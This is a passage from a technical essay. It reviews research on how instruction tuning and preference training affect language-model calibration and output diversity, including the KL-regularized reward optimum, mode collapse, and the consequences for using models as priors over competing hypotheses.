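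The ECE considers only the option with the highest probability. Oh and Hwang also computed the static calibration error (SCE), which applies the same comparison to the probabilities of all the options. A model that divides its probability 70/20/5/5 and one that divides it 70/10/10/10 have the same ECE if they are right equally often, but their SCE can differ. Oh and Hwang computed both measures with three readouts: the summed scores of all the tokens in an option's text, the score of its lowest-scoring token, and the score of the option's letter. The SCE rose for every model on every task with the letter, but fell by 1 to 6% for two models on some tasks with the lowest-scoring token.

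Oh and Hwang call these the stricter conditions and conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration. They chose the SCE after seeing that it gave the more consistent result, so the agreement across models is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. They also report relative changes, so a small absolute rise, such as from 0.01 to 0.02, counts as a doubling. But the SCE is the better measure for a prior, because a prior needs accurate probabilities for more than the most likely hypothesis.

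How much calibration worsened depended heavily on the model. OLMo-7B had the largest relative increase on every task and Qwen2-72B the smallest, and the order of the models between them barely changed across tasks. Since the models have similar architectures, Oh and Hwang attribute the differences to the data and algorithms that each developer used for tuning. Their comparison can't separate the effects of data and algorithms because it includes only one tuned version of each model.

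### Which stage does the damage?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that SFT damaged calibration and preference training preserved it, the reverse of what one might expect given that SFT keeps the log loss. They took LLaMA-7B through both stages and measured its ECE on ordinary text, on the names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU. For SFT they compared equal-sized samples from Alpaca, which an OpenAI model had generated from 175 seed tasks, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written.

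SFT on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and the harm grew with each of three passes through the data. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original, but further passes made calibration worse. Training only a LoRA adapter almost eliminated the deterioration. RLHF on top of the Alpaca model made no significant difference. The table also includes two lineages for which He and colleagues tested the released checkpoint from each stage on MMLU. Two of the three lineages use PPO for reinforcement learning.

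| Lineage | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B tuned on Alpaca (Zhu and colleagues) | ECE rises with each pass | Little further change (PPO with LoRA) |
| LLaMA-7B to AlpacaFarm (He and colleagues) | Confidence rises | Confidence rises further (PPO) |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr (He and colleagues) | Confidence steady, calibration preserved | Confidence rises sharply (DPO) |

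The evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration is weak. Zhu and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter during RLHF, and their own experiments had shown that LoRA also limits the harm from SFT. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the answers, and the model had already lost much of its calibration before RLHF began. AlpacaFarm started from the same base model and also used PPO, yet its confidence kept rising.

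The evidence that SFT can damage calibration is stronger, but the damage depends on how developers carry out the tuning. Of the tuned models that He and colleagues studied, only the Mistral SFT checkpoint kept its base model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found much the same using sampled answers, but both groups started from Mistral-7B-v0.1, so their results are not independent. The tuning data may explain the difference from LLaMA. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca does more harm than OpenAssistant because its examples are so alike, and a plot of the responses by meaning shows tighter clusters for Alpaca. They present this explanation as an intuition and did not test it by varying diversity alone.

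He et al. tested LLaMA-7B on an artificial task, unrelated to any MMLU subject, in which the model had to pick the option containing a given word. The base model got 70% of these right. They then tuned it in six ways, using either SFT or DPO to teach it the answer format, the correct choice, or both. The versions taught only the format were about as well calibrated on MMLU as the base model was with worked examples. All the versions taught the correct choice became overconfident on MMLU, and DPO made them more overconfident than SFT did.

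Of the six versions, the DPO one that learned only the format reached 96% accuracy on the artificial task and stayed calibrated on MMLU. In this experiment, calibration depended on whether training pushed the model towards particular answers, rather than on whether it used SFT or preference training. The versions that learned the correct choice got at least 99.9% of the artificial questions right, so near-certainty was justified there, but they were overconfident when they carried it over to harder questions. He and colleagues point out that format and answer are hard to separate in open-ended conversation, so developers can't easily train on format alone.

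#### Distribution shift and label smoothing

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, give a similar explanation in more general terms. They compared open models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU and found that the tuned versions were overconfident regardless of the data the developers had used. They also fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on Tulu 3, an open instruction dataset, and calibration again got worse. This second experiment used only SFT, so preference training can't have caused the decline. The result is also evidence against the idea that SFT doesn't harm the calibration of Mistral models.

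They argue that SFT fits the model to a narrow set of conversations, while MMLU comes from a different distribution. They use an existing theorem to bound the calibration error on the new distribution. The bound gets looser when the model's internal features overlap more, and earlier work had found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. This isn't a proof, because a looser upper bound allows a larger error but doesn't imply one. The theorem also assumes that the output is a sum of functions of single features, which isn't true of a whole language model. Still, the explanation fits the other evidence well, particularly the growing harm from repeated passes over a small data set.

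Their remedy is label smoothing. Ordinary SFT sets the target probability of the next token in the example to 1 and of every other token to 0. Label smoothing takes a fraction β from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary of K tokens:

target = (1 − β) × (original target) + β/K

With β = 0.1, the target for the correct token is about 0.9, so training no longer rewards pushing confidence towards 1. In the experiments, this lowered calibration error on MMLU and barely affected accuracy. The benefit was clear in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but much smaller in the 3- and 1-billion-parameter models. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary has less capacity to become overconfident, so there is little for smoothing to correct.

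The label-smoothed loss is not a proper scoring rule. If a token's true probability is 60%, the loss is lowest when the model assigns it about 54%. Smoothing helps because this bias towards uncertainty offsets the overconfidence that SFT causes, but the two biases may not cancel on other kinds of questions. Uniform smoothing also adds the same tiny amount to the target probability of a serious rival hypothesis as to that of a meaningless token, so it can't restore odds that tuning has distorted.

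### Does the prompt format explain it?

Developers train chat models on conversations with marked user and assistant turns, so testing them on a plain list of questions, an unfamiliar format, might be unfair. He and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with the questions set out as a conversation. Without worked examples, the tuned models became underconfident with one style of lettering and overconfident with the other. In this format, adding examples improved their calibration, as it does for base models, but only to the level that the same models had reached with plain prompts. The format therefore changes the result but doesn't account for the overconfidence.

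*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) attributes miscalibration partly to the conversational format. It cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own output than when the user supplies it. A scientist could therefore get different values of P(True) for the same hypothesis depending on whether they typed it in or had the model propose it first.

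Tuned models are also more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Varying the paraphrase did little to improve the base model's calibration, which suggests that the model was already well calibrated on single wordings. The chat model's answers depended more on the paraphrase. When a model is used as a source of priors, this is a separate problem from overconfidence, because adjusting the temperature does not make two wordings of the same theory equally probable.

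### Newer models

More recent models show the same pattern, but apart from the Qwen3-14B pair that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, few of the figures compare a tuned model directly with its base model. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 3 12B needed a temperature of 3.3 to be calibrated on 40,000 two-option questions about latitude. A temperature that high would turn a probability of 99% into about 80%. Without the same measurement on the base model, we can't tell how much of this overconfidence came from tuning.

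*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning left the average ECE at 0.135, slightly lower than before, which the paper attributes to higher accuracy rather than better confidence estimates. Because the starting models were not base models, this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to calibration. Further SFT on the models' own correct reasoning lowered the ECE to 0.034, whereas SFT had worsened calibration in LLaMA-7B. The two SFT results could both hold if the effect depends on the content of the training examples and how closely they resemble the test.

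Public evidence is even scarcer for the largest commercial models. The September 2026 paper on calibration as a criterion still cites the GPT-4 report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration.

### What counts as a base model now

All these comparisons assume that the base model has had no instruction training of any kind. This was not quite true even of GPT-4, because OpenAI put part of the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into the pretraining data and later discovered that it had also included portions of BIG-Bench by accident. Developers now add such material deliberately and on a much larger scale. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write a large amount of pretraining text for Qwen3, including question-and-answer pairs and instructions. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) added instruction data and reasoning traces to a later stage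 of pretraining for its open model OLMo 3.

These checkpoints still learned only by predicting the next token, and the good calibration of the Qwen3-14B base model suggests that the practice does little harm on questions with known answers. A few billion tokens of instructions in a huge and varied collection are very different from three passes over Alpaca. The effect on open questions could be worse. If a tuned model wrote part of the training text and repeatedly named the same theory, the new base model would be calibrated to a literature in which that theory was unusually popular, and a test on settled questions would not reveal this.

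Access to base models is also uneven. Mistral released its Ministral 3 models in December 2025 in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Ai2 publishes both OLMo 3 base models and checkpoints from the separate stages of tuning, so researchers could measure the effects of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning within one current model family. Alibaba released base versions of the smaller Qwen3 models but not of the largest, and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 only in tuned form.

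Companies release the leading closed models only after tuning, and often without access to token probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely next tokens for some models, while Anthropic's returned none. Twenty tokens are enough to compare "True" with "False", but not to compute the probability of a whole sentence that the user supplies. Without token probabilities, users can only sample repeated answers and count how often each appears, or prompt the model for a percentage.

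## Why does preference training concentrate probability on a few answers?

RLHF trains a model to raise the average score that a reward model gives its answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that, if this were the only objective, the optimal model would always give the top-scoring answer, because any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average. This would be true even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and training tried every possible answer.

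Developers therefore usually penalize the model for moving away from its starting version. The penalty prevents total collapse, but at the strengths they normally choose, most of the probability can still move to one answer.

### The exponential-reward formula

For a fixed prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y under the starting checkpoint and π(y) its probability under the model in training. The objective is

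J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y. The second sum is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, and β sets how much a given divergence subtracts from the reward.

To find the maximum, imagine moving a little probability from one answer to another. The rate at which J changes with π(y) is

r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β

If this rate were higher for one answer than for another, moving probability towards the first would raise J. At the maximum, the rate must therefore be the same for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives

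π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the full derivation and shows that J has no other maximum.

Suppose a prompt asks for the cause of a disease, and the starting checkpoint gives theories A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The reward model scores them 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the three products are 0.50 × e¹⁰, 0.30 × e⁸ and 0.20 × e⁵, or about 11,013, 894 and 30. Dividing each product by their sum gives the third row of the table.

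| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.577 | 0.283 | 0.140 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 0.075 | 0.0025 |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | almost 1 | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻²² |

At β = 0.1, the odds of A against C rise from 2.5 to about 371, so new evidence would have to favour C by about 371 to 1 to make the two equally probable.

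*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum leaves some probability on every answer that already had any, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is of little practical use. At β = 0.1, theory C would appear about once in 400 sampled answers, and at β = 0.01 nobody would ever see it. Someone with access to token probabilities could still find it, but someone who can only sample would conclude that the model could not produce the theory.

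### Approval as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is the right way to understand RLHF. They treat the exponential of the reward as the probability that an output is "optimal", so the tuned model is the starting checkpoint conditioned on optimality. For example, if the reward were the log probability that a sentence is inoffensive, the optimum at β = 1 would be the original model's distribution over sentences, given that the sentence is inoffensive.

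For the three theories, the starting checkpoint proposes an answer and a judge accepts or rejects it. Only differences in reward matter, so the judge can be set to accept A every time, B 13.5% of the time (e⁻²) and C 0.7% of the time (e⁻⁵). The accepted answers are then A, B and C with probabilities 0.923, 0.075 and 0.0025. The "evidence" in this update is the judge's approval of the answer.

For a prior over theories, the update is justified only to the extent that approval depends on truth. Raters can look up the capital of France, so their approval is evidence about that answer, but they can't look up the cause of a disease that nobody understands. Their knowledge of the disease probably comes from the same literature that the base model learned from, and the rest of their judgement concerns clarity, tone and how convincing the answer sounds. Updating on their approval would then count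 the literature twice and add a preference for good writing.

The reward is also only an estimate of what people like. Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons. They doubt that a single true reward exists when people disagree this much.

### What happens to a 60:40 split

Reward models usually learn from such comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If a share p of raters prefers y to y′, then exp(r(y) − r(y′)) = p/(1 − p). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this into the exponential-reward formula. The result, which holds for both RLHF and DPO, is

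tuned odds = starting odds × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Reported values of β are typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If two answers start out equally probable and raters split 60:40, the tuned odds at β = 0.1 are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a split of roughly 98:2. An 80:20 split becomes 99.9999 to 0.0001. In the three-theory example, the reward gap of 0.2 between A and B means that raters prefer A in only 55% of comparisons.

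Raising probabilities to the tenth power treats a 60:40 split as if ten independent witnesses had all testified for the same answer, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5. This may be reasonable when disagreement is mostly careless error, because sharpening then works like a majority vote, which is more reliable than a single rater. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the Anthropic preference dataset they trained on, and that other researchers attribute much of this to random noise. But if raters split 60:40 because the evidence for two theories is nearly balanced, the split is the useful information, and sharpening destroys it. Rater errors are also unlikely to be independent when the raters learned the same textbook account.

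Slocum and colleagues propose a different penalty. The KL term does two jobs, keeping the model's outputs likely under the starting checkpoint and keeping them varied, and they give the second job its own coefficient, α. The optimum becomes

tuned odds = (starting odds)^(β/α) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/α)

With α = β, this is ordinary RLHF. With α = 1, a 60:40 split among raters stays 60:40. If β is 0.1, the starting odds are raised to the power of one tenth, so the checkpoint's odds of 2.5 to 1 in favour of A over C shrink to about 1.1 to 1. The model's probabilities then reflect almost nothing but raters' opinions. In the experiments, intermediate values of α worked best, since quality fell when α was large.

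### A target with one peak

One might expect collapse to be a fault of the training algorithm, which a better algorithm would avoid. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a perfect algorithm would reach. From the exponential-reward formula they derive the log odds between any two answers:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

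If two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which the paper describes as common, the target distribution makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Almost all of the probability therefore goes to one answer, and a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to that target.

The equation also gives the value of β at which a rarer but better-rewarded answer overtakes a more common one. In the paper's example, two answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95, so the order flips at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The strength of the penalty therefore affects both which answer is most probable and how large its lead is.

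When two answers have the same reward, the last term is zero and training leaves their odds unchanged for any value of β. This is the usual case in reasoning training, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1. If one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another before training, it still is at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want all good answers to be likely, but it's the best possible outcome for someone who wants the base model's odds between theories. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* limits the claim of mode collapse to common settings, where the target distribution "tends" to concentrate on one high-reward region.

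### Collapse between equally good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues found more collapse in one experiment than the formula can easily explain. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. According to the formula, this training should not change the odds between the two numbers. But with the standard objective, all but one of the runs, across several values of β, ended up producing a single number. Most of them settled on 1, which the model was already more likely to output before training.

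Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They analyse a model that chooses among a fixed set of answers, trained by gradient ascent on the average reward in very small steps. For answers i and j,

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where the advantage aᵢ is the reward of answer i minus the current average reward. The advantage is multiplied by the answer's own probability, so of two equally good answers, the more common one grows faster.

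Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 and a wrong answer 0.20, and the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the first gets an update of 0.10 and the second only 0.06. Under the equation, by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the odds of the first correct answer over the second have grown from 1.67 to about 3.75, even though both earn the same reward.

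Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal is slightly too strong. If only the two correct answers remain, both advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change, so random variation in the samples would have to push the model toward one of them. Their theorem also covers only the maximization of average reward, without a KL penalty. They describe the penalty as merely opposing the pressure to collapse, but with a fixed penalty the optimum still follows the exponential-reward formula, which preserves the starting odds between equally rewarded answers. The theorem is most relevant when the penalty is very weak or absent, or when training stops long before the optimum.

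Their remedy divides each answer's reward by its current probability, which is estimated from how often the answer appears in a batch of samples. In the simplified model, training then has a stable resting point where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. They compared the corrected version with GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt. In a grid world with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards of the rarer good answers so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum.

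Both remedies restore variety without restoring the earlier odds. Dividing by probability would give the three theories 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22, whatever the starting checkpoint had assigned them. The other method would give each theory a probability of one third if all three passed its threshold for a good answer. Equal probabilities suit a chemist who wants many different candidate molecules, but a prior has to distinguish between hypotheses.

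### Raters' preference for familiar text

The formula doesn't specify which answers earn high rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour typical text. They draw on psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. Their model of the reward is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + noise

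where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and α is now the strength of the bias towards text that a base model finds probable. Substituting this into the exponential-reward formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, only the first factor distinguishes them, and training raises the starting probabilities to the power γ. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the probabilities of the three theories change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Each theory's familiarity is then counted twice, once in pretraining and once in the raters' judgments.

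To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the answer with the higher log probability more helpful. The estimates of α with two base models were 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07.

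This is good evidence that reward rises with typicality, but weaker evidence that the cause is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign higher probability to the clearer one. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they relate a helpfulness rating to log probability per token, while the formula uses reward on the reward model's own scale and the log probability of the whole answer.

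The bias is also not the whole cause of lost variety. In a test on poems with the Tulu 3 models, which Ai2 built from Llama 3.1 70B, a measure of diversity fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after SFT, before any preference training, and then to 10.8% after DPO.

#### How much the prompt recovers

In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five, instead of a single answer. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list resembling what the model saw in pretraining. On the poems, the model after DPO retained about 67% of the base model's diversity with this prompt, compared with 24% with the ordinary prompt.

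A test with US states comes closer than the diversity of poems to showing that the probabilities are right. The researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name states with probabilities and averaged its stated numbers over ten trials. They compared these averages with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text, and found a KL divergence of only 0.12. With the ordinary prompt, the model kept answering California or Texas. On 40 similar questions, the new prompt also brought answer frequencies closer to those in RedPajama.

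For users of closed models, this may be the easiest way to see theories that the default answer leaves out. But RedPajama is only a proxy for Anthropic's unpublished training data, and lists of states are far more common in text than lists of rival theories with their probabilities. Even if the model's probabilities matched its training data perfectly, they would reflect how often people mention each theory, and so would have all the problems of a base model's prior.

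### When the change can be undone

The exponential-reward formula can run backwards:

π₀(y) ∝ π*(y) × exp(−r(y)/β)

Changing the temperature can recover the starting distribution without the reward of every candidate, but only if the reward is a linear function of the log of the starting probability, r(y) = c log π₀(y) + constant. The tuned distribution is then π₀ raised to the power 1 + c/β, and a temperature of 1 + c/β cancels the power exactly. Typicality bias among equally useful answers gives a reward of this form.

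In the three-theory example, restoring the original odds between A and B takes a temperature of 4.9, while restoring those between A and C takes 6.5. Applying 4.9 to all three theories gives about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16, which is fairly close to the original because the raters happened to rank the theories in the same order as the starting checkpoint. If the rewards had been 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 instead, the tuned probabilities would be 0.014, 0.166 and 0.820, and no temperature could make A the most probable again, since temperature never changes the order. This difference may help explain why one temperature largely corrected Anthropic's early RLHF models, whereas He and colleagues needed a different one for each task with Llama-2-Chat.

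Sampling software applies the temperature to each token separately. For answers longer than one token, this isn't the same as rescaling the probabilities of whole answers, and it can change how the answers rank. When Slocum and colleagues sampled two-sentence stories from a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4, some degenerated into fragments of code and non-words. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that existing sampling rules, including temperature, often fail to recover meaningful diversity. With a fixed list of theories and access to token probabilities, one can avoid the problems of per-token scaling by computing the probability of each complete answer and rescaling those probabilities.

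In principle, dividing out the reward recovers the starting checkpoint's probabilities however the reward ranks the answers, but small errors in the reward become large errors in the odds. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in one answer's reward changes its odds against another answer by a factor of 2.7, and at β = 0.01 by a factor of about 22,000. After DPO there is no separate reward model. The reward is β times the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the starting checkpoint's, so computing it requires the starting checkpoint, which already gives the probabilities we want to recover.

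### Where real training departs from the formula

In practice, π₀ is usually an SFT checkpoint, so perfectly undoing preference training would recover the SFT model's probabilities, including any overconfidence SFT had caused.

Real algorithms also only approximate the objective. Fan notes that PPO, GRPO and similar methods optimise substitutes for it, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. Some implementations may even apply a different penalty. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO may in effect have estimated the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two distributions. The optimum is then

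π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three theories at β = 0.1, this gives 0.848, 0.116 and 0.036, so theory C keeps about 14 times as much probability as under the usual penalty.

Preference training rewards individual strings, but a theory's probability after tuning is the total over all the strings that express it. The exponential weighting of reward gives most of the weight to the wordings raters like best. At β = 0.1, if a confident phrasing earns 0.2 more reward than a hedged one, training multiplies the odds of the confident phrasing over the hedged one by 7.4. If one theory is easy to explain confidently and tidily and its rival needs qualifications, training can shift the odds between them even when raters have no opinion about which is true.

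Finally, the formula describes the optimum only for prompts covered in training, and preference datasets contain few questions about unsettled theories. The probabilities for such questions depend on how the network generalises from other prompts, which the formula doesn't describe. The training data matter as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two OLMo 3 lineages that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but on different data, and found that the same method affected diversity differently in each.

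## How many candidate hypotheses does a tuned model stop producing?

String likelihood, P(True) and a stated percentage can only be used to score a theory that someone has already supplied. Measuring how often theories appear in a model's samples can also turn up ones nobody had listed. But a theory that never appears in the samples gets a prior of zero, which no experiment can raise.

The chance that n independent samples all miss a theory of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. In the example of the three theories, theory C had a probability of 0.20 before preference training and 0.0025 at the optimum with β = 0.1. A hundred samples miss it with these probabilities:

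- before training, 0.80¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion
- after training, 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 78%

For a 95% chance of seeing theory C at least once, a user needs 14 samples from the first model and 1,197 from the second. If C turns up once in a hundred samples from the second model, its estimated prior is 1%, four times the probability that model actually gives it.

Common sampling settings make this worse. Many experimenters use a temperature of 0.6 with a "top-p" of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Suppose each theory begins with a different token. The temperature setting raises theory A's probability from 92.3% to about 98.5%, so the top-p rule discards both B and C, and neither will ever appear, however many samples are drawn.

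### An early report and its correction

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who writes as janus, compared OpenAI's base GPT-3 model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. At a temperature of 1, the tuned model gave nearly the same reply every time to the question "Are bugs real?", often assigning more than 99% probability to each token. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The tuned model's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to the base model's.

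Janus attributed the collapse to RLHF in the post's first title, but added a correction after learning that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post, reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It found more collapse in this model than under RLHF, and found that some RLHF models had higher-entropy outputs than base models.

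SFT can narrow a model in this way because it trains the model on only the answers raters liked best. This conditions the model on approval, much as the reward formula does.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found less diversity after RLHF than after SFT, according to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that Kirk and colleagues saw the drop in summaries, both within and across prompts, but no meaningful difference in instruction following.

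### Losses at each stage

The most detailed measurements come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras. They drew 16 answers per prompt from each of 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, on 15 tasks including summaries, code, stories and contested questions. Their main measure is the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, computed from sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning).

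The Think lineage was trained on reasoning traces generated by two other models, and the Instruct lineage on a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
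| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the broader data restored some of the variety that the narrow data had removed. DPO then removed much of it again. The two lineages ended with almost the same level of variety, which makes it hard to attribute the loss to any single stage.

RL-Zero still produced nearly all the candidate hypotheses, even though it was trained without a KL penalty, which Sinha and colleagues predict leads to collapse. It may not have trained long enough to collapse. Its variants correctly answered only 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

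Karouzos and colleagues also estimated the effective number of different answers among the 16. It fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 after all the tuning, and to 1.3 on GSM8K. The wording stayed as varied or became more varied over the same stages, so a user who skims 16 replies from a tuned model may not notice that nearly all of them give the same answer.

Think lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on tasks that resemble open questions, with drops of 78% on a set of contested topics and 79% on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, a majority vote over 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer for every model, because the popular misconception won the vote. Suppressing the written reasoning did not restore the variety.

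These figures are only a rough guide to how many theories are lost. The experimenters sampled every checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which narrows the base model's output too. Embedding distance also doesn't distinguish two rival mechanisms from two descriptions of the same mechanism.

### Tests with a known correct distribution

More varied answers aren't always better, so a test with known correct probabilities is useful. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from the base model and from each of four tuned versions, at two sizes. The base models' answers were not perfectly even, and 7 was the most common. The tuned models favored 7 more strongly, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base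 models' answers. The SFT version was the closest to uniform of the four. Every 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

In a game of hide-and-seek, the model picks a hiding place and an opponent who can see the model's probabilities searches the most likely one. The model's loss rate is then the average probability it assigns to its most likely place. A player choosing uniformly at random would lose about 14% of the time. At 70 billion parameters, the base model lost 24.5% of the time, the SFT version 46.9% and Meta's own instruction-tuned version 69.0%.

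West and Potts also asked for ten random integers in one reply. The tuned models then covered the range much more evenly, and some of the larger ones covered it more evenly than the base model did. They did this by avoiding repeats. A truly random list of this kind most often contains three repeats, while the tuned models' lists most often contained none. A request for ten theories probably works the same way, and a list that names each theory once doesn't show how probable each one is.

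### Can a prompt bring a missing view back?

If tuning only makes a model favour one theory, a user could still ask it to reason from another. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models can still do this after one-sided training. They used everyday dilemmas in which two opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, support different actions. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

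Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data, even on topics left out of training. As training continued, instructions to answer from the opposite side worked less and less well. The models also got worse at the simpler task of identifying which of two answers expressed a given value. When they failed to follow an instruction to switch sides, they had usually failed at this simpler task too, so outright refusal explains only a small share of the failures.

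The loss was reversible. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the Llama checkpoints whose steering and recognition had dropped to almost zero, using only recognition questions. Both abilities rose above 90% on new questions, while the default answers stayed mostly one-sided. Some checkpoints that no longer selected the opposing option could still generate free-form arguments for it, though this ability declined with further training.

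The training was deliberately extreme, and Dierking and colleagues say it doesn't represent deployed models, which are trained on many objectives at once. The starting models had also already been tuned by their developers. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a suitable prompt can always recover what a model leaves out by default. If the same thing happens with theories, a model trained heavily to favour stress as the cause of ulcers might derive the predictions of a bacterial theory less accurately, which would make its likelihoods less reliable as well as its prior.

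### Models that are too varied

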